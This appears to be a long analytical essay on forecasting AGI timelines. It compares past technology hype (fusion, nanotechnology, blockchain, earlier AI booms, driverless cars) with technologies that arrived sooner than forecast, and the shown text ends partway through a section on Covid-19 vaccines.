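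Even a gain of 4.13 is far from enough for a power plant, because it leaves out most of the electricity the lasers used. John Holdren, who studied plasma physics and later became President Obama's science adviser, counts that electricity in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated 2026). He optimistically estimates that a generator could have turned the energy from NIF's best shot into about an eightieth of the electricity that went in. NIF fires at most two shots a day, while a plant would need about ten a second, or more than 400,000 times as many. Each fuel pellet cost about $10,000 when Holdren last checked, and a plant would need pellets that cost no more than a few cents.

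Wurzel and Hsu (2021) warned in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that meeting Lawson's requirements was only one of many equally important factors in whether a fusion design could succeed commercially. A plant also needs materials that survive constant neutron bombardment, a way to breed its own tritium, and a price that customers will pay. A technical measure can therefore show real improvement for decades without leading to a commercial product.

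Fusion's supporters sometimes point out that the triple product grew about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. IFP thinks this is the wrong comparison, because chips already worked. A machine that barely works is still not much use when its performance doubles, and successful inventions have usually improved much faster at that stage. Guglielmo Marconi increased the range of radio from about 30 feet in 1894 to about 2,100 miles in 1901, a factor of 370,000. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far a technology is from being useful, as well as how fast it is improving.

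### Fusion's current dates, and what AI has in common with it

Investors were still enthusiastic about fusion in 2026. Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July, the most in the six years that the Fusion Industry Association had reported a total, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Banks (2026), in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, reported that about 70% of fusion firms still expected commercial electricity by the 2030s.

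Helion, an American startup, has the most aggressive date. It plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). In September of that year, however, Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reported that the company was hedging on its timeline. A week later, Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*, reported that investors had put in more money despite the uncertainty about the Microsoft deal.

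Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the largest American fusion company, is aiming for the early 2030s, according to IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026). Its case is stronger because it has already built and tested its superconducting magnets, the part that reviewers doubted most. Shankland wrote on the company's own blog in August that its test machine would start operating within months (*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, 2026). The company designed the machine for a gain above 10, so even a disappointing result might pass breakeven. Holdren would still bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

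AI resembles fusion in one uncomfortable way, its reliance on *scaling laws*, which are rules of thumb drawn from experiments. For example, doubling the radius of a tokamak might make the plasma hold its energy four times as long. From the 1970s, tokamak builders relied on such rules, which they could use without knowing why they held. AI developers also extrapolate from scaling laws that they cannot fully explain, and a smooth curve does not show how much further either field has to go.

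AI has two advantages over fusion. AI systems far short of AGI can already do useful work, whereas a fusion machine has no electricity to sell until it passes a very demanding threshold. Investors are therefore less likely to give up on AI halfway, though this does not show that AGI is close. Developers can also test new AI models within months, while fusion researchers may wait decades for the next large machine. Physics Today's *Fusion power's future* notes that electric rocket propulsion benefited from this kind of quick, frequent testing.

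### Nanotechnology's change of target

The grand promise of nanotechnology came from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. In a 1981 paper, he proposed designing proteins as a first step towards machines that could build other molecules. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described how this might lead to *molecular assemblers*, tiny machines that would put reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. He wrote that assemblers could make almost any product cheaply, repair cells and build copies of themselves. Drexler argued mainly about what the laws of physics allow and much less about dates, so his vision is harder to score than Bhabha's.

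Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the idea was impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley pointed out that a chemical reaction involves several atoms moving together in a tiny space. An assembler would need many "fingers" to control each of them, and the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms would bond to them and not come off.

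Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. Cells already contain a molecular machine, the ribosome, that builds proteins by following genetic instructions. In their 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that this kind of biological chemistry depends on water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said that his assemblers would instead position molecules mechanically and would not need water.

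They disagreed about whether positioning alone could drive a wide enough range of reactions, reliably enough to be useful, and neither had an experiment that could settle the question. In 2006, a US National Research Council panel concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems might perform, and it recommended experiments.

By then most public money was going elsewhere. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in 2000, defined the field as work on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). That definition covers coatings, catalysts, sunscreen particles and the smallest parts of computer chips, none of which requires an assembler. Scientists who had never intended to build an assembler could now call their work nanotechnology, and many had a financial reason to do so.

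Mihail Roco, a leading figure in the initiative, and his colleague William Bainbridge forecast in 2001 that nanotechnology in this broader sense would be worth $1 trillion a year by 2015. The market-research firm Lux Research later estimated that sales of "nano-enabled" products had passed that level by 2014, but it counted the full price of products in which nanotechnology was only one component. A forecaster could therefore classify nanotechnology as a famous failure or as a forecast that came true a year early, depending on which promise they pick.

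Nobody had built a general-purpose assembler by 2022 or by 2026, though other parts of the field succeeded. The leading mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 used tiny fat particles to carry their genetic instructions into cells, and David Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, the route Drexler proposed in 1981. The lack of an assembler is weak evidence about whether one is possible, because few people seriously tried to build one. Drexler blamed the initiative's leaders for steering money away from the original goal. They could fairly answer that many chemists thought the goal was unworkable, so the lack of funding partly reflected a technical judgement.

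AI differs from nanotechnology because several large companies say they aim to build AGI and spend heavily on it, so if they fail, it won't be for lack of effort. But the meaning of "AGI" could change, as the meaning of "nanotechnology" did. A company under pressure might announce AGI when its system met only a weak definition, and a prediction would then seem to have come true even though nobody had built what people originally imagined. Forecasters can guard against this by fixing a strict definition in advance, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its 2026 survey.

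### Blockchain's missing customers

A *blockchain* is a record of transactions that many computers keep together, so users don't have to trust a single owner with it. Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009, is based on one. Between about 2015 and 2019, consultants and technology companies promised that ordinary businesses would soon use blockchains to track cargo, settle trades and verify identities.

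Some of these promises included numbers. In a 2015 World Economic Forum survey of more than 800 executives and experts, 58% expected blockchains to store a tenth of the world's economic output by 2025. The measure is odd, since it compares a stock of assets with a yearly flow of income, but the forecast failed by a wide margin. Even at their 2025 peak, all cryptocurrencies together were worth a little over $4 trillion, which is less than 4% of annual world output.

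Two prominent business projects collapsed in November 2022. One was TradeLens, which the shipping company Maersk and the technology company IBM had launched in 2018 to share shipping documents between ports, carriers and customs offices. When they closed it, Maersk said that the platform was viable but that too few companies in the industry had joined. Rival carriers had an obvious reason to hesitate about a system that a competitor had helped create.

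The Australian Securities Exchange also abandoned its plan to move share settlement to blockchain-style software, writing off about A$250 million. Engineering was a large part of the problem, since an outside review had found serious flaws in the design. "Mostly a failure of demand" is a fair description of business blockchains in general, but not of every project.

By then, experts had already noticed the lack of customers. In Gartner's *Metaverse, Web3 and Crypto* (2022), the analyst Avivah Litan said that the technology was mature enough for many business uses but that no "killer apps" had caught on with companies. Pew Research Center's *The Metaverse in 2040* collected explanations from specialists, including Steve Wilson, an expert on digital identity. He wrote that blockchain's designers had solved one "very dry problem", preventing people from spending the same digital coin twice without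 relying on an umpire. Most businesses already have an umpire, such as a bank, an exchange or a court, so an ordinary database is usually simpler for them.

Vint Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet's basic protocols, called blockchain "oversold" and mentioned technical limits, including how many transactions a blockchain can handle in a given time. Others in the same collection were more hopeful. James Gannon, who worked full-time on blockchain in health care, expected it to become an unremarkable part of the internet's infrastructure. That could still happen, but it is much less than companies promised in 2017.

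Blockchain survived where people wanted what it offered. Bitcoin and *stablecoins* both outlasted several crashes. Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers try to keep each one worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar. Their total value passed $300 billion in 2025. People use them to trade other cryptocurrencies, to send money abroad and to hold dollars in countries where that is difficult.

Companies have dropped expensive AI pilot projects, as they did with blockchain. But a laboratory could build a system that meets a strict definition of AGI before most businesses have worked out how to use it, so weak sales would delay AGI mainly by making investors less willing to fund the next model. The blockchain comparison is more useful for forecasts about AI's economic effects, such as whether world growth will exceed 15% in a year, because those depend on widespread use.

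### Why one base rate is not enough

A forecaster who records only whether each technology arrived as promised will count three failures out of three. Even a fairer sample, with the successes included, would combine causes of failure that have very different implications for AI:

| Kind of failure | Example | Early warning | If it happened to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Fusion | Funded projects keep missing technical milestones | AGI arrives late or never |
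| Target | Nanotechnology | Funders adopt a definition that omits the original goal | Companies announce an "AGI" that fails a strict test |
| Demand | Blockchain | Pilots work but attract few users | AGI may arrive on time but change the economy slowly |

The reason for expecting AI to fall short determines which news should change a forecast. If a new AI model solves problems that earlier ones could not, someone who expects AI to stall like fusion should become less confident of that, but someone who thinks businesses won't find a use for AI has little reason to change their forecast. A sharp rise in paying customers should change the second person's forecast but hardly affect the first's. A forecaster who has only the combined failure rate cannot tell which of these developments to watch.

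Defenders of the argument from past hype can reply that the class groups technologies by how people make promises about them, not by how they work. A forecaster can use the count without knowing what caused each delay, as with the neighbours' kitchens. Ambitious projects need years of funding before they have results, so the people who run them have to raise expectations early. Physics Today similarly says that optimism can shape predictions more than hard facts do when a technology is at an exploratory stage. Fusion scientists in the 1950s and blockchain companies in 2017 were in this position, and AI companies now have to raise enormous sums too.

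This is a good reply, and it justifies some suspicion of any date given by someone seeking money. But if the reference class consists of promises, it has to include every promise made in the same circumstances. The 1955 Geneva conference is a convenient test, because Time reported several promises from the same week. The Americans said that a fission plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, would start supplying Pittsburgh in 1957, and it did. Britain planned to get 40% of its electricity from fission by 1975 but got roughly a tenth, and the fusion power Bhabha predicted did not arrive.

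All three promises came from nuclear enthusiasts who wanted to impress governments, so a forecaster who considered only who made them and why would have discounted them equally. But fission was much further along than fusion. A small Soviet fission plant had been running for a year, and an American reactor had briefly powered a town in Idaho that July, while nobody had yet produced a controlled fusion reaction that could generate useful power. Someone who knew this could have trusted the date for Shippingport and doubted Bhabha's date for fusion.

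## Checking the comparison with earlier AI booms

Earlier AI booms are the closest comparison for today's, and the XPT teams mostly had them in mind when they wrote about failed predictions. But the record is less one-sided than people usually think, and some of the quotations that critics repeat are disputed or are not about human-level AI.

### The first boom and the missed dates

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the funding request that gave the field its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for support for ten people to work for two months in the summer of 1956. They hoped for "a significant advance" on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They gave no date for a machine with human intelligence, so the proposal is a poor example of a missed deadline for AGI. But they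 misjudged the main obstacle, which they thought was "our inability to write programs" that made full use of computers, rather than the computers' capacity. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704, a leading machine of the period.

The dated predictions came soon afterwards. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked many of them back to their original sources. The main ones come from Herbert Simon, from Marvin Minsky, who helped write the Dartmouth proposal, and from the British mathematician I.J. Good:

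| Year | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1960 | Simon: machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| 1962 | Good: intelligent machines will set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| 1967 | Minsky: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Missed |
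| 1970 | Good: an "ultraintelligent machine" will exist | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |

Good's central date moved from 1978 to 1994 in the eight years between his two forecasts, so it receded by two years for every year that passed.

Simon's 1960 forecast is the most famous of these, though writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because comparative advantage is about who does which job most economically, and people can have it even when machines are better at everything. Simon made a clear claim about what machines would be technically able to do, and it turned out to be wrong.

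A still bolder quotation is much less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, others who spoke to the reporter complained of invented quotations, and the article misnames Alan Turing as "Ronald".

### What stopped the early programs

Most early AI programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps. With ten choices at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. Researchers called this growth the *combinatorial explosion*. It hardly mattered in simplified problems, but real-world problems had too many possible sequences for any computer to search.

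The best-known program of the period, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU of 1971, answered questions in fluent English about an imaginary table covered with blocks. Researchers hoped its techniques would extend to language in general, but they did not. Winograd later admitted he had carefully scripted the demonstration. Machine translation ran into a related problem, because choosing the right word often requires knowing what a sentence is about. The US government cancelled its funding for translation after a critical review in 1966.

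In 1973 the British research council that funded university science published the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), a survey of AI by James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, with replies by four other scientists. Lighthill concluded that AI had fallen far short of its promises and blamed the combinatorial explosion in particular. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field, as McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, and had no stake in it. He still found the main technical problem, which is a point in favour of outsiders.

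The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the AI research community grew steadily throughout the 1970s. He points out that membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. The British collapse was real, and the US defence research agency DARPA did cut its AI funding at about this time, but the field as a whole did not go through the "AI winter" of the usual story, in which funding and interest collapsed.

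Many researchers had also been less optimistic than Simon and Minsky. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The first group's forecast had failed by 1992 and the second's by 2022, but the largest group could still be right. Grace (2015) remarked in *Michie and overoptimism* that these respondents don't seem especially optimistic, although early AI predictions are famous for being absurdly optimistic.

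A careful forecaster could have found good reasons for doubt at the time. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, said that pattern recognition and judgement might need a different type of computer, one in which groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described job. This fairly describes the neural networks behind current AI. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the hype after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon after more than 40. He admits that he made this guess knowing how things turned out. If he is right, the way to avoid the first boom's mistake was to take an inside view by looking closely at the technology.

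### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The AI boom of the 1980s was about *expert systems*, programs that apply hundreds of if-then rules taken from human specialists. The computer maker DEC used the most prominent one, XCON, to work out which parts each customer's order needed. XCON's first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988.

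In 1981 Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, warned that the US would lose the computer industry unless it responded. In 1983 DARPA started its own programme, with a self-driving military vehicle as one of the test cases.

Progress stopped because putting knowledge into the machine by hand cost too much. Engineers had to interview specialists, write their knowledge down as rules, and revise the rules whenever the business changed. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few companies could afford that. The programs also could not learn, and they gave unreliable answers to questions near the edge of what their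 rules covered. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that even a good system often handled only a small part of a professional's job. For example, automating diagnosis saved doctors little time because they spend most of their time on other things.

DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for expert systems collapsed soon afterwards. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992. Its engineers had relied on special computers built for fast logical reasoning, but ordinary computers improved faster, and faster reasoning did not supply the knowledge the systems lacked. Watkins, drawing on a *New York Times* article from June 1992, lists the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers among the project's benefits.

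Muehlhauser concludes that the AI hype of the 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow software, although critics often count the decade as a second failed promise of human-level AI. One collection of published forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three were extrapolations of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The decade is good evidence that companies and governments can overpay for a limited form of AI, but it adds much less to the record of failed AGI dates.

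Some of the decade's most accurate warnings came from people working in AI. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale described to a conference panel a "worst case scenario" for the next five years, in which the military's autonomous vehicles and the Fifth Generation project failed, start-ups closed, and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the word AI. McDermott called this unlikely, but much of it happened.

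### What collections of predictions show

Famous quotations are a biased sample because people remember the most embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a larger collection of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these 95 to a single year and measured how long after the prediction it fell. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

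They also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected lifespan, so the data don't support it.

The most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts predict the same dates, is based on a misread column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* shows that the column used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then compared people by profession. Among researchers who specialised in AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. The groups are small, but the AGI specialists, who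 most wanted to build AGI, still tended to predict it in about 20 years.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares forecasts made before and after 2000, using a cleaned version of the data with 65 predictions. People in both periods predicted human-level AI in a similar number of years. The six predictions made before 1980 were all less than 30 years ahead, unusually optimistic even for this collection. Most of the predictions are public statements, and surveys of similar people tended to give dates about a decade later. People who expect AI soon presumably have more reason to announce it.

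These results support discounting public predictions, but they do not show that recent ones will fail. Predictions made in 2012 that looked 16 to 25 years ahead could not be scored in 2026, because their dates fall between 2028 and 2037. The resemblance to failed predictions is also partly a selection effect, since a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed by then. This excludes 50-year predictions made in the 1970s. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people questioned by a single interviewer in 2011 and 2012.

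### Kurzweil's record

The XPT teams disagreed about whether to treat Ray Kurzweil as a cautionary example or an authority, and his record gives some support to both views. In a 1999 book, he made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2020, 34 volunteers assessed 105 of the statements about 2019. They rated about half of them false, another 15% weakly false, and about a quarter true or weakly true.

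Five statements were false according to every assessor who judged them. They were about virtual reality and similar technology, such as phone calls that routinely project three-dimensional images into the eyes. The volunteers gave Kurzweil credit for predicting that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and still worry about databases that record their every move. Two failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, briefly came true in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had existed for years, but few people had wanted to use it that way.

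Kurzweil did better on his predictions for 2009, when a similar assessment found about as many hits as misses. However, he was a poor judge of his own accuracy, so others should score his predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that he claimed 102 correct predictions out of 108 (94%), while one outside assessment rated 30% true and 57% false. Even 30% is respectable for specific predictions made ten years ahead, most of which could have gone wrong in many ways.

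Kurzweil's best-known prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. He has kept to that date for more than 25 years, whereas Good kept moving his later. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego asked people to chat for five minutes with a person and a computer, then say which was human. The participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires a much harder test, with two-hour interviews. Still, 2029 looked realistic in 2026, and a computer may pass the Turing test sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition of AGI is more demanding than even the test in the bet.

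Kurzweil's failed predictions about virtual reality are a real flaw in his record, but they were weak grounds for dismissing his 2029 date, because eye displays and language models depend on different technologies.

### Driverless cars

DARPA's abandoned vehicle had successors. In 2004 the agency held a race for driverless cars across about 150 miles of desert, and the best entry covered a little over seven. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google hired some of the winning engineers and started its own project, later called Waymo, in 2009. By the middle of the 2010s, cars were driving themselves on public roads with a person ready to take over, and executives began naming dates:

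| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin (2012): ordinary people will be able to ride | 2017 | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Elon Musk (2016): a Tesla will cross the US without a touch of the controls | 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| General Motors (2017): a commercial robotaxi service in large cities | 2019 | Its company Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
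| Musk (2019): a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025 |
| Ford (2016): mass-produced robotaxis without steering wheels | 2021 | Ford stopped funding the developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft's John Zimmer (2016): most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Still far off in 2026 |

Engineers had quickly learned to handle ordinary driving, which left the *long tail*, the many situations that are each rare but together happen often. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

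Rare events also make it hard to prove that a car is safe. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND studied the problem in 2016. If a car has the same death rate *r* per mile, its chance of driving *N* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*rN*). Setting that chance at 5% gives:

*N* = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

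A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance. Companies can learn faster by using simulations and counting less serious crashes, but they still need evidence, however confident they are in the software.

Companies then pulled back from self-driving cars. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permit. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. Self-driving trucks were late as well. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter from an expert panel led by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, notes that social scientists had studied how to help displaced truck drivers because of predictions that turned out to be "wildly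 optimistic". To bring more discipline to the subject, Brooks had published predictions about self-driving cars, with dates up to 2050, and set out to score himself every year (*Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*; Brooks, 2019).

Waymo kept going, and by early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, with nobody in the driver's seat. Baidu and other companies ran large services in Chinese cities. The long tail of unusual situations still caused problems. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road, waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do, and the company suspended its service. Waymo also had to recall its software that month because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

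Whether this is a failed promise or a late one depends on which promise you mean. Brin predicted five years and it took eight, a modest delay for a new kind of machine. Zimmer's forecast was much further off, since robotaxis still provided only a tiny share of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. A forecaster who called driverless cars overhyped in 2022 would have been right about the missed dates, but anyone who inferred that the cars would not work would have been proved wrong within a few years.

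The history of self-driving cars supports adding years to AGI forecasts between an impressive demonstration and reliable use, particularly in work where mistakes kill people. It gives less reason to expect a long delay before a laboratory builds a capable system. A programming assistant can run its code, find the error and try again, but a car cannot undo a collision. If AGI is defined as AI that can do nearly every task in every office occupation, though, rare situations would matter again.

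### What repeated failure is evidence of

The earlier AI booms were not independent trials, so two or three failures out of two or three is weaker evidence than the count suggests. Feigenbaum had been Simon's student, and the founders of the first boom trained many of the people who led the second. Haigh identified seven AI textbooks from the 1970s whose eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three of the eight had written their doctorates under Minsky. Researchers in both periods mostly represented knowledge as symbols and rules that people wrote, and they all worked with slow computers. If human-level AI needs millions of times more computing power than anyone had in 1985, a dozen different research programmes would all have failed for that one reason, and an observer would have learned very little from the twelfth failure.

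Current systems don't share the limit that ended the 1980s boom. Senator observes that expert systems relied on hand-coded knowledge, while large language models learn it from text. Current systems may have a limit of their own, but showing that requires evidence about deep learning. Senator expects the current enthusiasm to wane, but still lists an "explosion" among the possible endings, in which a technology meets its expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

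Technologies that eventually work also have a history of failed predictions. The computer chess champion that Simon predicted arrived 30 years late. Machine translation lost its American funding in 1966 and is now an everyday tool. In a 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich took two sentences to dismiss attempts to build learning programs from random networks, because none had "met with any degree of success". Neural networks came to dominate the field about 30 years later. Rich was right about the record at the time, but readers who concluded that the approach had no future would have been badly wrong. Since people start predicting an important invention long before they can build it, early failures are weak evidence about whether it will ever arrive.

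The earlier AI booms are evidence about the people making the predictions. Simon, Minsky and Good knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, but their predictions were wrong by decades. The executives who promised driverless cars had working prototypes, test fleets and private data, and most of them missed their dates too. Knowing a technology well evidently doesn't teach people to estimate how much work remains, especially when they learn of their mistakes only decades later.

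That criticism applies to some members of the field much more than others. Respondents to the 1972 survey were more cautious than the field's celebrities, older researchers warned younger ones about hype throughout the 1980s, and people who answer surveys give later dates than people who make announcements. Because of this history, a forecaster can reasonably add several years to a publicly announced AGI date, and should make a smaller correction to an anonymous survey of researchers. Neither correction is nearly large enough to move a date from the next decade to the next century.

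## Adding technologies that arrived sooner than forecast

People who argue from past hype chose fusion, nanotechnology, business blockchains and the early AI booms because they had disappointed people. This is *selection by outcome*, choosing cases by the result one wants to measure. Suppose engineers made 100 ten-year promises in 1990 and broke 90 of them. A critic who collects only broken promises would find a failure rate of 100%, and would find the same rate if the engineers had broken only ten.

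To avoid this, a forecaster might collect every dated promise in one year's issues of an engineering journal, and only then look up what happened. Some of those technologies would turn out to have arrived on time, and some sooner than well-informed people expected.

### Five early arrivals

| Technology | Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Ernest Rutherford (1933): "moonshine", with the means then available | First reactor in December 1942 |
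| Solar power | International Energy Agency (2015): about 34 gigawatts of new panels a year | 593 gigawatts in 2024 |
| Genome sequencing | US government plan (1990): a human genome by 2005 | Finished in 2003 |
| Covid-19 vaccine | Anthony Fauci (March 2020): 12 to 18 months | First authorisation of a fully tested vaccine after nine months |
| Computer Go | Rémi Coulom (2014): perhaps ten years | Program beat a top professional in 2016 |

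In 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking "moonshine" (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986, *Nuclear Fission*). The full remark is more careful than that one word suggests, and it was correct at the time. Physicists at Rutherford's laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, but only about one proton in 100 million hit its target, so the machine used far more energy than it released. In 1936 Rutherford added that slow neutrons might change this if someone found a way to produce them using little energy.

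The physicist Leo Szilard read about the 1933 speech in *The Times* and thought of a way round the problem the same day, as Adams (2013) recounts in *Anniversary*. If each splitting nucleus released neutrons that split others, the reaction would sustain itself. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor on 2 December 1942, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*.

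Other scientists made clearer mistakes. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote practical energy seemed. In 1924 the biologist J.B.S. Haldane had expected people to reach the Moon before they could use nuclear energy, but the first reactor came 27 years before the Moon landing. Past hype also gave people reason to doubt. Newspapers had claimed since 1903 that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world, but thirty years later radium was mainly used to treat cancer and make watch dials glow. Anyone who applied the argument from past hype in 1933 would have sided with Rutherford.

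Early in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", then explained that he meant 10%. Commenters on *Failures in technology forecasting*, an online essay about such cases, disagree about whether this was an error. Things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so the reactor does not show that Fermi's estimate was bad. But most people would take "remote" to mean something much less likely.

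#### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes scenarios based on current and announced policies. It does not call them forecasts, but many people use them that way. Breyer (2015), in *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?*, noted that the agency's central scenario assumed about 34 gigawatts of new solar capacity a year, although the world was about to install at least 50 that year. *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (pv magazine, 2018) reported that additions in the 2018 edition declined to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035. The world had already installed 98.9 gigawatts in 2017, according to an industry estimate that the German broadcaster DW cited.

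Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the pattern behind these misses. The agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay about level. Its record was therefore a useful base rate that favoured the optimists. By the mid-2010s, a forecaster who had checked that record could have adjusted the agency's solar figures upwards. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* shows that Greenpeace's scenarios were also too low, so dislike of solar power cannot be the whole explanation.

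Breyer, who works on scenarios for fully renewable energy, later examined three decades of the agency's outlooks with two colleagues at LUT University in Finland. They noted in pv magazine that even its 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had solar additions peaking in 2040, at 657 gigawatts a year. The world came close to that in 2024. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the IEA's 2025 outlook has additions averaging 540 to 650 gigawatts a year until 2035. That is again close to the current level. The IEA may be right this time, because every technology that spreads along an S-shaped curve eventually levels off, and the agency's past underestimates don't show when solar will.

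#### Genome sequencing, vaccines and Go

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,500 in late 2015. Had it halved every two years, as the cost of computing roughly did under Moore's law, it would still have been about $780,000. Sequencing was therefore very early compared with computer chips, but roughly on the schedule its funders had set. In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health set goals of a $100,000 genome within five years and a $1,000 genome within ten, and laboratories more or less met both.

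The Covid-19 vaccines arrived sooner than either insiders or the historical record suggested. In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, who directed the US government's infectious-disease institute, said that a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months. Paul Offit, a co-inventor of a rotavirus vaccine, thought this "ridiculously optimistic". His doubt fit the historical record, since the fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020. Scientists already knew which protein to target from years of work on related coronaviruses, and governments paid for factories and doses before the trials had finished. The infection was also so common that a trial with more than 40,000 volunteers reached a clear result within four months. Someone using earlier vaccines as a reference class would have missed these advantages, because those vaccines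 had been developed under different conditions.

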